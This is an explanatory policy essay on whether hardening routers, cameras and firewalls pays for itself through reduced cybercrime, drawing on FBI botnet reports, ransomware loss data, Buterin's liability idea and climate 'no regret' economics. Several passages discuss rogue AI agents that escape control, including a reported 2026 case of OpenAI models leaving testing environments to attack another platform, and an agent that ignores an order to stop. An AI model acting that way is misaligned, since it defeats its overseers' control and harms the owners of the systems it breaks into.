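# Is hardening connected devices worth it for cybercrime alone, and does calling it AI safety help?

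## The argument and where it comes from

Hardening means making connected equipment difficult for outsiders to take over. Connected equipment is any device or computer that someone can reach over a network, from a webcam or home router to a company's firewalls and servers. This is mostly dull work, such as installing security updates, changing factory-set passwords, switching off services that don't need to be reachable from the internet, and throwing out models whose makers no longer fix them. Security agencies recommend hardening because of crime. Some people who worry about advanced AI now recommend it too, for a reason of their own.

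The argument is that society should fix the security weaknesses in connected devices now. Criminals hijack these devices every day, controlling them without the owner's permission, and use them for extortion, fraud and attacks on websites. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, including running commands on computers, could get in through the same weaknesses. If an agent went rogue, acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, badly secured devices would give it places to run, hide or attack from. On this argument, fixing the weaknesses would take away some of those options, and the reduction in crime would justify the work even if the worry about rogue agents proved wrong. This is called a no-regret measure, meaning one whose benefits exceed its costs even if the uncertain risk it also addresses never materialises.

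The argument depends heavily on the words "paid for itself". Criminals do harm with hijacked cameras, but securing the cameras could still cost more than that harm. An AI agent might also want different machines from the cameras a fraudster wants, even if both would exploit some of the same weaknesses.

### How criminals take over a device

The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) describes SocksEscort, a criminal service that the FBI estimates had taken over and sold access to about 369,000 devices since 2020. The great majority were home and small-office routers.

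The operators scanned the internet for devices with an exposed, vulnerable service, then used a known flaw to run their own code on them remotely. On certain models, a small program then inspected the device and downloaded the group's malware, AVrecon, if it wasn't already running. AVrecon contacted the operators' server every 60 seconds, exchanging the words "PING" and "PONG" until the server sent a command. One command opened a tunnel to a relay, which let a paying customer send traffic that seemed to come from somebody's house. A household connection used in this way is called a residential proxy, and customers value it because websites' filters and block lists tend to let its traffic through. The devices under one operator's control together form a botnet.

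Most of the hardening measures counter a step in this sequence. An update fixes the known flaw. Turning off remote administration, or limiting who can reach it, gives the scanner less to find. Changing the factory password keeps out people who would use it to log in. The FBI suggests replacing a device once its maker has stopped issuing updates, because flaws discovered later won't be fixed. It also advises owners to separate routers and cameras from important systems on their network, because many of these devices cannot run antivirus software and an owner may never notice an infection.

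The FBI's account also shows why hardening routers is difficult. Many routers do not update themselves, so the owner has to log in to an administration page or reload the device's built-in software by hand. On some models the operators had already replaced that software with a version that contained AVrecon and silently disabled updates, leaving the device infected more or less permanently. On others a reboot removed the malware, but in at least one case the operators' servers detected the loss and broke in again through the same hole. Hardening therefore prevents infections much better than it removes them, and a programme that starts today may do little about equipment that criminals already control unless it is replaced.

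### Who loses when a device is hijacked

The person who loses money is often not the person who owns the device, and this varies by crime.

In a ransomware attack, intruders get into an organisation's network, lock its files and demand payment to restore them. The most important equipment here is edge devices, meaning the firewalls, VPN gateways and routers that sit between the organisation's network and the internet. The FBI says malware on such a device can let an intruder move further into the network, steal data and deploy ransomware, although investigators did not directly observe this with the AVrecon malware. The organisation that failed to secure its firewall then faces the ransom demand, so it has its own reason to improve security, even though its customers or patients may suffer too.

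A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods a target with traffic from many machines until the target stops working. The machines usually belong to people who have no connection to the dispute and may not notice that their devices are being used. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets named Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, reported that most of the devices were things like webcams, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, and that the targets included some US Department of Defense websites. Some of the attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In court filings that SecurityBrief summarised,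 prosecutors alleged that Aisuru alone issued more than 200,000 attack commands. Some victims reported losses and repair costs of tens of thousands of dollars, and some attacks came with extortion demands.

Fraud through residential proxies is connected to the router even less directly. SocksEscort's customers apparently used it for advertising fraud, banking fraud, romance fraud and password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on a great many accounts. The victims are account holders, advertisers and people deceived by fake romances. The router contributes only an address that looks innocent, and a determined fraudster might have found another, so it is hard to say how much of the loss to attribute to the router. For both DDoS attacks and fraud, though, the harm from neglected devices falls mainly on strangers, which economists call an externality. Owners who bear little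 of that harm have little reason to spend time updating their devices.

### Buterin's liability proposal

Liability law exists to close that gap between those who neglect a device and those who suffer for it, and hijackable equipment entered the AI debate through liability. Since late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, has promoted a programme he calls d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack without handing more power to a central authority. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he sorted defence into four kinds: conventional defence and protection against disease in the physical world, and protection against hacking and protection against scams and falsehoods in the world of information. He counted hacking separately from scams because any reasonable person can agree on who the attacker is in a hack. He said critics kept telling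 him that nobody had much incentive to pay for all this, and that it might suit a world with fifty years to prepare for powerful AI but not one with five.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, asked which regulation he would support if AI risk were high and time were short. His first answer was liability. He thought making users liable gives the best incentives, since the user decides what the AI does, but a user may be anonymous or far too poor to pay for a catastrophe. He also saw the companies that develop models or offer them as a service as reasonable targets, because they have money and influence over safety. Finally, he suggested looking further along the chain for parties more certain to have resources and putting liability on "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over", an option he considered under-explored.

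Under Buterin's rule, the owner or operator of any kind of equipment would be liable only if an AI took it over, for example by hacking, as part of carrying out a catastrophically harmful action. The rule is meant to create a very broad incentive to secure the world's infrastructure, especially computing and biological infrastructure. But an owner would owe nothing under it if their webcam joined an ordinary DDoS botnet or their firewall let in a human ransomware gang, so the incentive depends on the prospect of a catastrophe.

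In 2026 OpenAI models left their testing environments and attacked another platform, so rogue agents are no longer purely hypothetical. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), co-director Ryan Calo doubted that a criminal case would succeed, because the company or individual behind the models would have to have been at least reckless. Buterin's rule would not have applied either, because there was no catastrophe. If it had applied, the owner of the platform that the models broke into would have been held responsible.

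Buterin does not say whether an owner who had installed every update would still be liable, or how a court should divide the damage among the owners of a million routers. The rule does not mention manufacturers. He introduced it while looking for parties with deep pockets, and the owner of a ten-year-old home router is not one, so the rule makes more sense for a data centre. The suggestion takes up only a few sentences of a long post, and Buterin hedged the whole approach, so these points are not quite criticisms. He wrote that liability does not reach militaries, which he regards as the most likely source of an AI disaster. He also called his regulatory strategies temporary stopgaps and warned against enthusiasm for putting liability everywhere.

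Six months later, in *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) made the broader case without the liability rule. He was answering a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads within a few years to something like utopia or to human extinction. He objected that the scenario has one AI's powers grow rapidly while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. He wanted defence to focus more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on hunting down attackers, and he thought that making the world less vulnerable was worth trying "regardless of how the next 5-10 years of AI go". That is close to the no-regret claim, though he doesn't estimate the costs.

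He also admits to being unusually hopeful about computer security. Once good AI bug-finders are available to everyone, he expects developers to run them before releasing any code, leaving attackers little to exploit. He makes an exception for components that are not critical to security, where he thinks makers will keep using their gains to add features. Webcams and video recorders, which make up the big DDoS botnets, look very much like that exception. Better code in next year's products also won't protect a router that stopped receiving updates years ago.

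### The same measure from people who doubt the danger

The argument is politically interesting because people who think rogue superintelligence is unlikely reach much the same conclusion. The fullest statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against the intentions of its developer or user, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

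Their case for hardening starts from misuse. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive email may be running a marketing campaign or a phishing attack, and the model has no way to tell which. Safeguards inside the model therefore either block honest uses or miss dishonest ones, so the main defences have to sit downstream, in email filters, browser protections and operating systems that refuse unauthorised access. They extend the point to misalignment. Such defences don't depend on the attacker's motives, so hardening critical infrastructure and improving cybersecurity will, they write, also protect against AI systems that act against their makers' intentions.

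They refuse to settle policy by multiplying the probability of an AI catastrophe by its cost. There are no similar past events or precise models to base the estimates on, so they are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. Instead, they look for policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong. The result is a programme of resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society is better able to limit the damage. They call three of its four classes of measure "no regret": strengthening institutions such as the free press, building the knowledge and expertise that good defence requires, and interventions that would help whatever AI becomes. This last class includes early warning systems, defences against identified AI risks, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI themselves. The remaining class, which includes the open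 release of AI models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

Replacing old routers is not named on the list, but it fits under defences against identified risks. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor use "no regret" for policies that help in every future they consider. Such a policy can still cost more than it returns, so their classification does not establish that hardening pays for itself. They are also less enthusiastic than Buterin about liability, which they think suffers from uncertainty about causation and may discourage the development of technology. They would welcome fear of AI leading governments to address dangers they have long spent too little on, but they warn that relabelling existing risks as AI risks and then favouring AI-specific remedies would be "highly counterproductive".

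An earlier version of the case came from researchers who do consider advanced AI potentially catastrophic. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguished changing which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from adapting society to capabilities that have already spread. They compared this with the difference in climate policy between cutting emissions and building for a warmer world. Controlling capabilities gets harder over time because the price of reaching a given level keeps falling. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users with access to a model's files can also remove its safeguards cheaply.

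They traced harm along a chain, from developing a capability, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact, and identified where adaptation can break the chain. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or costlier to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, finding and patching security flaws counts as defence, and backup power for hospitals counts as remedy. Securing a home router is harder to classify. When criminals or an AI agent want the router to attack someone else, securing it is closer to avoidance, which in this scheme includes keeping an AI system away from resources it needs.

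Bernardi and colleagues use these examples to illustrate a way of thinking and make no claim about the merits of any particular measure. The hackers they describe are terrorists using AI. They describe loss of control as institutions gradually handing decisions to AI systems, and the remedies they list for it are human oversight and auditing. Their paper therefore gives more direct support for hardening devices against people who use AI than against an AI agent that seizes machines for itself.

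By the end of 2025 the two camps had put some of their agreement in writing. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor joined several AI 2027 authors in saying that many actions make sense in any possible future. They agreed, for instance, that using AI can help defenders respond to cyberattacks. The agreement is general and includes no cost estimate for a programme to secure webcams. The AI 2027 authors also expect means of control other than alignment to fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman, so on their view hardening would matter mostly against weaker systems. AI companies have taken up the theme as well. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* rests on the premise that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, leaving limited time to protect hospitals, water treatment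 plants and the infrastructure of the internet.

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI can support hardening connected devices for different reasons. Their agreement leaves four questions open. Would hardening prevent enough ordinary cybercrime to justify its cost? How much protection would it add against AI agents, which may be able to use other machines instead? Does presenting hardening as protection against advanced AI (the AI-safety label) win political support that the case from ordinary crime does not? And does that label draw money and effort towards the wrong equipment?

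## How to test whether a measure pays with or without AI risk

Whether hardening prevents enough crime to justify its cost is partly a matter of arithmetic, but people have to agree on which costs and benefits to count before they can argue usefully about the answer. Climate economists had this argument over the same phrase decades ago and identified several ways the calculation can go wrong.

### "No regret" in climate policy

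In 1990 governments were considering cuts in greenhouse gases without knowing how fast the climate would change, how well any response would work or what it would cost. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote in its *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III* (1990) that the most effective responses, especially in the short term, would be "beneficial for reasons other than climate change and justifiable in their own right". Its first example was energy efficiency, which saves fuel whatever the climate does. Another was cutting CFCs, which also destroy the ozone layer. The IPCC made this recommendation while admitting that nobody had yet assessed the costs and benefits in detail. People who recommend hardening because of AI have mostly also done so before such an assessment.

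The IPCC (1995) later defined a "no regrets" measure as one whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, equal or exceed its cost to society, even without counting the benefits of limiting climate change. This definition is stricter than Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the phrase for policies that help in every future. It is also stricter than giving the uncertain benefit a low probability, because it leaves that benefit out entirely.

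The phrase "cost to society" also means that benefits to other people count. Cleaner air for the neighbours is a benefit even if the person who saved the fuel earns nothing from it. Similarly, updating a home router can be a no-regret measure because it spares a stranger from a DDoS attack, although the owner gains almost nothing.

A measure that fails this test may still be worth taking. The IPCC thought that ordinary caution and the risk of climate damage gave governments reasons to go beyond no-regrets measures. But any further measures would need support from the climate argument.

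### If it saves money, why has nobody done it?

In 1995 the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* reported agreement that energy efficiency could improve by perhaps 10 to 30 per cent above existing trends over two to three decades, at no net cost or even at a profit. If so, it was strange that firms and households weren't already making these improvements, because people don't usually pass up savings.

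The dispute arose partly because analysts used different methods. "Bottom-up" analysts examined technologies one by one and found that developed countries could cut emissions by 20 per cent within a few decades at little cost or even a saving. Others modelled whole economies from the "top down" and found that substantial cuts below 1990 levels might cost several per cent of national income. Even for the modest aim of holding emissions at 1990 levels, most of the estimates the IPCC reviewed ranged from a gain of about $60 billion a year for the rich countries of the OECD to a loss of about $240 billion a year.

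*No Regrets Options*, in the IPCC's 2001 assessment, explains why careful people disagreed so widely about whether cutting emissions must reduce output. It uses a curve showing the largest emissions cut an economy can make at each level of output. An economy on the curve has no waste left, so any further cut reduces output. An economy below the curve can cut emissions and produce more at the same time. Top-down modellers assumed that the economy started on the curve, and bottom-up analysts mostly assumed that it started below, so each side's answer depended in good part on that assumption.

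It is the same mistake to judge spending on device security without looking at why devices are unpatched. Someone who assumes that companies and households already buy a sensible amount of security will conclude that more would cost more than it returns. Someone who only compares a list of unpatched firewalls with the price of a patch, which is often zero, will conclude that there are easy gains everywhere.

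*Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2015) reviews possible reasons why people don't adopt energy-saving technologies that appear to pay. It separates technologies that would pay for the adopter from those that would pay for society as a whole. Connected devices include both kinds. If a company leaves its firewall unpatched and then pays a ransom, it has hurt itself, and that needs explaining. A household that ignores a hijacked router is much less puzzling, because the harm falls mostly on other people.

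Engineers may have overestimated the savings because they missed some hidden costs or got their forecasts wrong. Gerarden and colleagues cite a review of 42 energy-saving programmes in which home retrofits achieved between 15 and 117 per cent of the predicted savings. When Mexico subsidised new refrigerators, it saved a quarter of the electricity that the World Bank had forecast, and new air conditioners increased consumption. Gerarden and colleagues caution that researchers may have chosen to check the most exaggerated forecasts, and some programmes saved more than predicted.

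The warning still applies to security. Even a free patch takes staff time to test and install, may require a hospital to take its network down for an evening, and sometimes breaks something that worked. A count of patched devices, like an engineer's forecast, may greatly overstate the benefit, because it measures what a programme did to the equipment rather than how much crime it prevented.

The savings may also be real, but the market may give people poor information or weak reasons to pursue them. Landlords with efficient flats struggle to prove it to tenants, so some may include energy in the rent as a signal. The maker of a well-secured camera has a similar problem, because shoppers can compare picture quality much more easily than software quality. People also misjudge costs they can't see. In surveys, they overestimated the energy costs of computers and underestimated those of water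 heaters. Energy users at least get a regular bill, while the owner of a hijacked router gets none for the harm it does.

That harm to strangers is probably the most important market failure here. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same difficulty in preparing for AI failures. The benefits spread across many people, while the burden falls on those who have to slow down or pay for spare capacity, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else. The paper is about AI companies and governments, but the description fits router owners at least as well.

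Incentives can also be split, so that one person pays for an improvement and another benefits. In California, owner-occupied homes are 13 per cent more likely than rented ones to have insulated outer walls, and 20 per cent more likely to have insulated ceilings. The same problem occurs within businesses. Experience from Green Lights, a programme that helped firms install money-saving lighting, suggested that they hadn't installed it earlier partly because incentives differed between divisions. Similarly, an IT department that buys a firewall out of its own budget doesn't receive the money the company saves by avoiding a ransom. With home routers, even more parties are involved. An internet provider may choose the router, the manufacturer decides how long to issue updates, the household plugs it in, and somebody else suffers the attack.

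One remedy is to charge the companies that are able to fix the problem. Japan makes vending machine operators pay for the electricity their machines use on other people's property, which gives the operators a reason to choose efficient machines. A similar rule for routers might charge manufacturers or internet providers for neglecting security. They can fix many devices at once, which the owners covered by Buterin's liability rule mostly cannot.

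Whether hardening pays depends partly on which explanation is right. If hidden costs explain why a company hasn't patched its firewall, hardening may not pay. If a market failure or split incentive explains it, the gain is real, but getting it requires a policy, and policies need inspectors, testing and enforcement. The IPCC concluded that market failures are necessary for a no-regrets opportunity but not sufficient, because correcting them must also cost less than it gains. The effect of a market failure can also be small. Gerarden and colleagues report that the poorer insulation and appliances in rented homes account for only a few per cent of the energy those homes use.

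The dispute never produced a single accepted estimate. In 2001, the IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits* reported agreement that some no-regrets opportunities existed, though estimates still varied widely with the assumptions. The IPCC (2007) still warned that studies usually left out some of the external and implementation costs.

### The sum

For each crime, take the yearly loss (L), the attributable share (s), which is the part of that loss that depends on equipment the programme covers, and the fraction of that part which hardening prevents (p). Multiply them, add up the results for all the crimes, and subtract the programme's yearly cost (C):

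Net benefit from crime alone = sum of (L × s × p) − C

The benefit of protection against rogue AI agents is a separate term, A, which can be added afterwards. Hardening is a no-regret measure only if the result is positive without A.

The fraction p has to allow for displacement, which happens when attackers switch to other devices or methods after defenders harden some. If hardening blocks 60 per cent of the break-ins it covers, and half the blocked attackers find another way to do the same damage, then p is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Climate economists call the same problem "leakage", where emissions cuts in one region push emissions up in another. In 1995 the IPCC thought estimates of leakage varied too widely to give policymakers much guidance.

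The calculation also has to exclude whatever would have happened anyway. Some owners would have replaced their routers next year without any programme, so paying them to do it now gains only one year of better security. The cost, C, should include the owner's time and the government's expenses as well as the price of the equipment. A $60 router that lasts five years costs about $12 a year, ignoring interest, and replacing equipment as it wears out is usually cheaper than scrapping it early.

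The figures below are pure invention, to show how the test works. Real losses come in the sections on each crime.

| Crime | Yearly loss | Attributable share | Fraction prevented | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $10bn | 0.4 | 0.3 | $1.20bn |
| DDoS attacks | $2bn | 0.8 | 0.2 | $0.32bn |
| Fraud | $20bn | 0.05 | 0.2 | $0.20bn |
| Total | | | | $1.72bn |

A programme that costs $1.2bn a year pays for itself by reducing cybercrime alone, with $0.52bn to spare. One that costs $2.5bn a year for the same effect falls $0.78bn short, so to break even it also needs a reduction in AI risk worth at least $0.78bn a year.

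A crime that causes large losses may add little to this total. In the example, fraud causes twice the losses of ransomware but contributes a sixth as much, because so little of it depends on hijacked equipment. Ransomware contributes the most, so a 10 per cent error in any one of its three inputs changes the total by $120 million, compared with $32 million for DDoS attacks and $20 million for fraud.

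Displacement is the input most likely to change the result. If three-quarters of the blocked ransomware gangs find another way in, instead of the half assumed in the example, the fraction prevented falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The total then falls to $1.12bn, and the $1.2bn programme no longer pays for itself. Displacement can also affect every row at once, whereas an error about ransomware losses affects only one. If all three fractions are 30 per cent lower, the cheaper programme roughly breaks even. And p is hard to observe because it depends on what attackers would do after a change that hasn't happened.

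The attributable share of fraud could change the result in the other direction. A share of 0.05 makes little difference, but at 0.25 fraud would contribute $1bn, the total would reach $2.52bn, and even the expensive programme would just pass. Anyone who attributes a quarter of all fraud losses to residential proxies therefore needs good evidence that the fraudsters couldn't have committed the fraud without them.

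### How a good total can hide a bad purchase

A package can pass this test although its most expensive part fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the $1.2bn programme consists of the following:

- Patching company firewalls costs $0.4bn and avoids $1.1bn of losses.
- Removing default passwords and closing exposed services costs $0.1bn and avoids $0.4bn.
- Replacing unsupported home routers and cameras costs $0.7bn and avoids $0.22bn.

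The programme gains $0.52bn a year overall, but it would gain $1bn without the replacements, which lose $0.48bn. An advocate could truthfully say that the programme pays for itself, even though more than half the money goes on the loss-making replacements.

Economists avoid this by asking what the next bit of spending adds. In the textbook version that the IPCC described, a government keeps cutting emissions until the cost of one more cut equals its benefit. For hardening, the practical version is to remove one measure at a time from the estimate and see how much the avoided losses fall. The other measures have to stay in the estimate because they affect each other. Patching a firewall achieves little if attackers can log in with a default password, so doing both may prevent more crime than the total from doing each alone.

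Whether a measure pays also depends on the owner. As Gerarden and colleagues point out about energy, a technology can pay on average and still lose money for some adopters. Replacing an old firewall might be clearly worthwhile for an insurance company but not for a workshop that could restore all its files in an afternoon. A rule that makes everyone replace the same equipment by the same date would apply to both.

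### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that hardening connected devices is worth the money may mean that the benefits of reducing cybercrime alone exceed the cost, that the benefits exceed the cost once reduced AI risk is included, or that hardening does more good than the best other use of the money.

A programme that pays for itself by reducing cybercrime alone should appeal even to someone who doesn't believe in the threat of rogue AI agents. In the example, only the $1.2bn programme pays for itself this way, so it counts as "no-regret" and the $2.5bn programme doesn't.

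The $2.5bn programme may still be sensible, as fire insurance is even for people whose houses never burn down. But its supporters have to defend an estimate of the AI benefit, and assuming a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any programme. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the programme covers its shortfall by lowering the yearly chance of it by about one in 13,000. Nobody could realistically measure a change that small, or show that it hadn't happened. Including A in the main sum could easily make the crime figures irrelevant. Its likely size is covered in the section on whether advocates overstate hardening's contribution to AI safety.

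Beating the best other use of the money is an even harder test. If $1.2bn spent on offline backups would avoid $2.4bn of losses, then choosing hardening instead leaves society $0.68bn a year worse off, which most people would call a regret. The IPCC mentioned a broader definition under which a no-regrets policy must not rule out even better outcomes, but noted that researchers on cutting emissions hadn't adopted it. The comparison matters less if a government can afford both, though the benefits still overlap, because a company with good backups loses less to ransomware and so hardening saves it less.

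### Where AI-assisted crime belongs

Criminals now use AI, so without a rule to separate them, the crime rows and the AI term could count the same losses twice. Losses count as present-day crime as long as people are directing the work, however capable the software is. This includes a gang using a language model to write phishing emails or setting an AI agent to search for unpatched firewalls. The AI term covers only agents acting outside human control. Mengesha makes a similar distinction, listing AI agents that commit or assist crime at scale separately from a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.

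Losses from AI-assisted ransomware count as crime rather than as part of A because sceptics of A can still accept them. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, doubt that AI will escape human control, but they take misuse by people seriously and want defences against it. Putting these losses in A would make the case from crime look weaker than it is, and a sceptic who ignored A would also ignore losses they accept. Including them in both would count the same ransom twice.

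L should therefore be the losses expected over the programme's life, and last year's figure may understate them. But more AI-assisted crime doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for hardening, because AI may also help attackers get round it. If AI doubled ransomware losses in the example to $20bn but halved the fraction prevented to 0.15, hardening would still avoid $1.2bn.

Some incidents are hard to classify. If a criminal sets an agent to extort hospitals and leaves it running unattended, the damage counts as cybercrime, since the agent is doing what its user wants. If the agent later ignores an order to stop and keeps breaking into machines, the damage from then on belongs to the AI term. So does the damage from the attack by OpenAI models that left their testing environments in 2026. The test excludes such incidents, even though they have happened, because it is meant to show whether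 hardening would be worth the cost to somebody who gives rogue agents no weight.

Victims often won't know who, if anyone, controlled a break-in. It seems reasonable to count an unexplained break-in as ordinary crime until investigators find signs of a rogue agent, but that default will be less reliable if such agents become common.

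## Ransomware and the equipment attackers enter through

Ransomware accounted for most of the savings in the worked example, but those figures were invented. Insurers, investigators and security companies have published real figures for the losses and the routes attackers use. These figures differ so much that the choice of source could determine whether hardening saves more than it costs.

### From break-in to ransom note

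Akira is a typical ransomware operation, in which one group maintains the ransomware and a website for publishing stolen files, while other criminals carry out the attacks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident investigators, reports that Akira was the malware they found most often in ransomware cases.

The attackers first need a way into the organisation's network. They may exploit a flaw in its firewall or in the VPN gateway that staff use to log in from home, or they may use a guessed or stolen password. They may also email an employee a malicious link, phone the help desk pretending to be a colleague, or come in through a supplier. Many gangs instead buy access from a specialist. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ reported by The Record.

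Hardening works best at this point because it removes known flaws and weak passwords. But a criminal with a valid password can still get through a fully updated gateway unless it also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone (multi-factor authentication, or MFA). Hardening also can't stop an employee from running a malicious file, and the security of a supplier's equipment is up to the supplier.

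Once inside, the attackers map the network, collect more passwords and try to gain administrator privileges. Patching is of limited help at this stage. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83 per cent of incidents in which intruders gained extra privileges involved no software vulnerability. Intruders often relied on badly configured systems, excessive permissions and other people's passwords. Removing default passwords from internal servers and switching off unused services would give them fewer opportunities. Attackers also increasingly use the same remote-support software as IT departments, which makes them harder to tell apart from staff.

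Next, the attackers copy files out of the network so that they can threaten to publish them. The insurer Coalition found that 70 per cent of its 2025 ransomware claims involved both theft and encryption. These claims cost $302,000 on average, twice as much as those with encryption alone, according to its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). A hardened firewall does little against an intruder who already has an administrator's access.

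Akira then encrypts files on local and shared drives, deletes the copies Windows keeps for recovery, and leaves a ransom note. At this stage, a backup that the intruders can't reach matters more than hardening, though it doesn't undo the theft. In a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that backups helped restore data in 66 per cent of the cases where attackers had encrypted it.

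Victims often learn of an intrusion only when they receive the ransom demand. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the organisation learned about it from the attackers, and the median time from break-in to discovery was nine days. A company that can't keep intruders out therefore has roughly a week to notice them.

### What ransomware costs

The lowest official figure for ransomware losses comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public. It lists 3,611 ransomware complaints with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year, so a calculation that used this figure would make ransomware look negligible.

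The FBI explains why its figure is too low. The figure normally excludes lost business, staff time, wages, files, equipment and the cost of outside specialists. Some victims report an attack without giving any loss, and the total doesn't include cases reported directly to FBI field offices. As a result, it leaves out most of the damage.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates only ransoms, but for the whole world. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's totals as $820 million for 2025 and $892 million for 2024. Both figures can rise as analysts link more cryptocurrency accounts to gangs. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, and it says the 2025 total may pass $900 million, which would turn the fall from 2024 into a small increase. TRM Labs, another tracing company, counted about $850 million in ransoms for 2025. According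 to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026), TRM also reported $1.3 billion in "ransomware-linked volume", a broader category than ransoms.

Ransomware payments have stayed fairly flat although attacks have risen sharply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports from the Chainalysis data that the proportion of victims who paid fell from 63 to 29 per cent in a year. Coalition says 14 per cent of its affected policyholders paid, while Sophos says 48 per cent of organisations with encrypted data did. Estimates of the typical payment vary even more, from a median of just under $60,000 at Chainalysis to $769,000 at Sophos, which surveyed organisations with at least 100 employees.

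Recovery costs far more than ransoms. Sophos puts the average recovery bill at $1.7 million per incident, 11 per cent more than a year earlier. Insurers see smaller sums, partly because their customers are different and partly because policies don't cover every cost. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* puts the average ransomware claim at the insurer At-Bay at $508,000.

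Lost business can exceed both. An attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 disrupted online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring for weeks. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, cites an estimated loss of £300 million. The Record put the damage from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover at over $2.5 billion, about three times Chainalysis's estimate of all ransomware payments worldwide that year.

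The UK government's much broader 2025 estimate is that significant cyberattacks cost British businesses about £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of national income. This includes attacks without ransomware, so it can't be used as an estimate of ransomware losses, but it suggests that totals based on ransoms or complaints miss most of the harm.

The Sophos figures give a crude estimate of the worldwide loss. Of every 100 victims in the survey, 56 had data encrypted and about 27 of those paid. At the median payment, their ransoms total roughly $21 million, against $170 million in recovery costs. If the same ratio held everywhere, Chainalysis's $820 million in ransoms would imply a total loss of about $7.5 billion. The calculation mixes a median with an average, and the ratio may differ between large and small companies. The estimate still looks low, because Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land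 Rover, two companies in one country, would account for almost two-fifths of it.

### How much of it comes through equipment

Five companies publish detailed figures on how attackers get in, and each sells products or services to its own customers. SANS, a security training organisation, compared several of the 2026 reports and cautions that each reflects its publisher's own cases.

| Publisher | Whose cases | What it sells | How attackers got in |
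|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches of all kinds from almost 100 contributors, including police and insurance brokers | Telecoms and security services | Software flaws 31%, phishing 16%, misused passwords 13% |
| Mandiant | Ransomware attacks on its clients | Investigations and security services | Access from an earlier intruder 30%, flaws 27%, guessed passwords 20%, stolen passwords 10%, compromised websites 10% |
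| At-Bay | Ransomware claims by its policyholders | Insurance and security services | VPNs 73%, where the route was known |
| Coalition | Its policyholders' ransomware claims in 2024 | Insurance and security services | Firewalls and VPN appliances most often |
| Sophos | Organisations that answered its survey | Firewalls, email protection and other security products | Malicious email and phishing 50%, stolen passwords 23%, flaws 18%, guessed passwords 6% |

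At-Bay's figures make the strongest case for hardening edge devices. The share of its ransomware claims in which attackers entered through a VPN rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 73 per cent in 2025. *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025* (At-Bay, 2026) draws on more than 6,500 claims of all kinds. It attributes over 40 per cent of the ransomware claims to the Akira gang, so the rise may partly reflect one gang's success against one manufacturer's devices. The title also slightly overstates SonicWall's share, which was 27 per cent.

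Sophos's survey gives almost the opposite impression. Only 47 per cent of respondents named a flaw, a stolen password or a guessed password as the cause. Within that group, 21 per cent said the attack began at a firewall and 8 per cent at a VPN, which together make up about 14 per cent of all attacks. Including the 38 per cent of the group who named other exposed applications and systems raises the total to about 31 per cent of all attacks. Cameras and similar connected gadgets accounted for 3 per cent of the group, or between 1 and 2 per cent of all attacks, so a programme to replace cameras or TV boxes would do almost nothing about ransomware.

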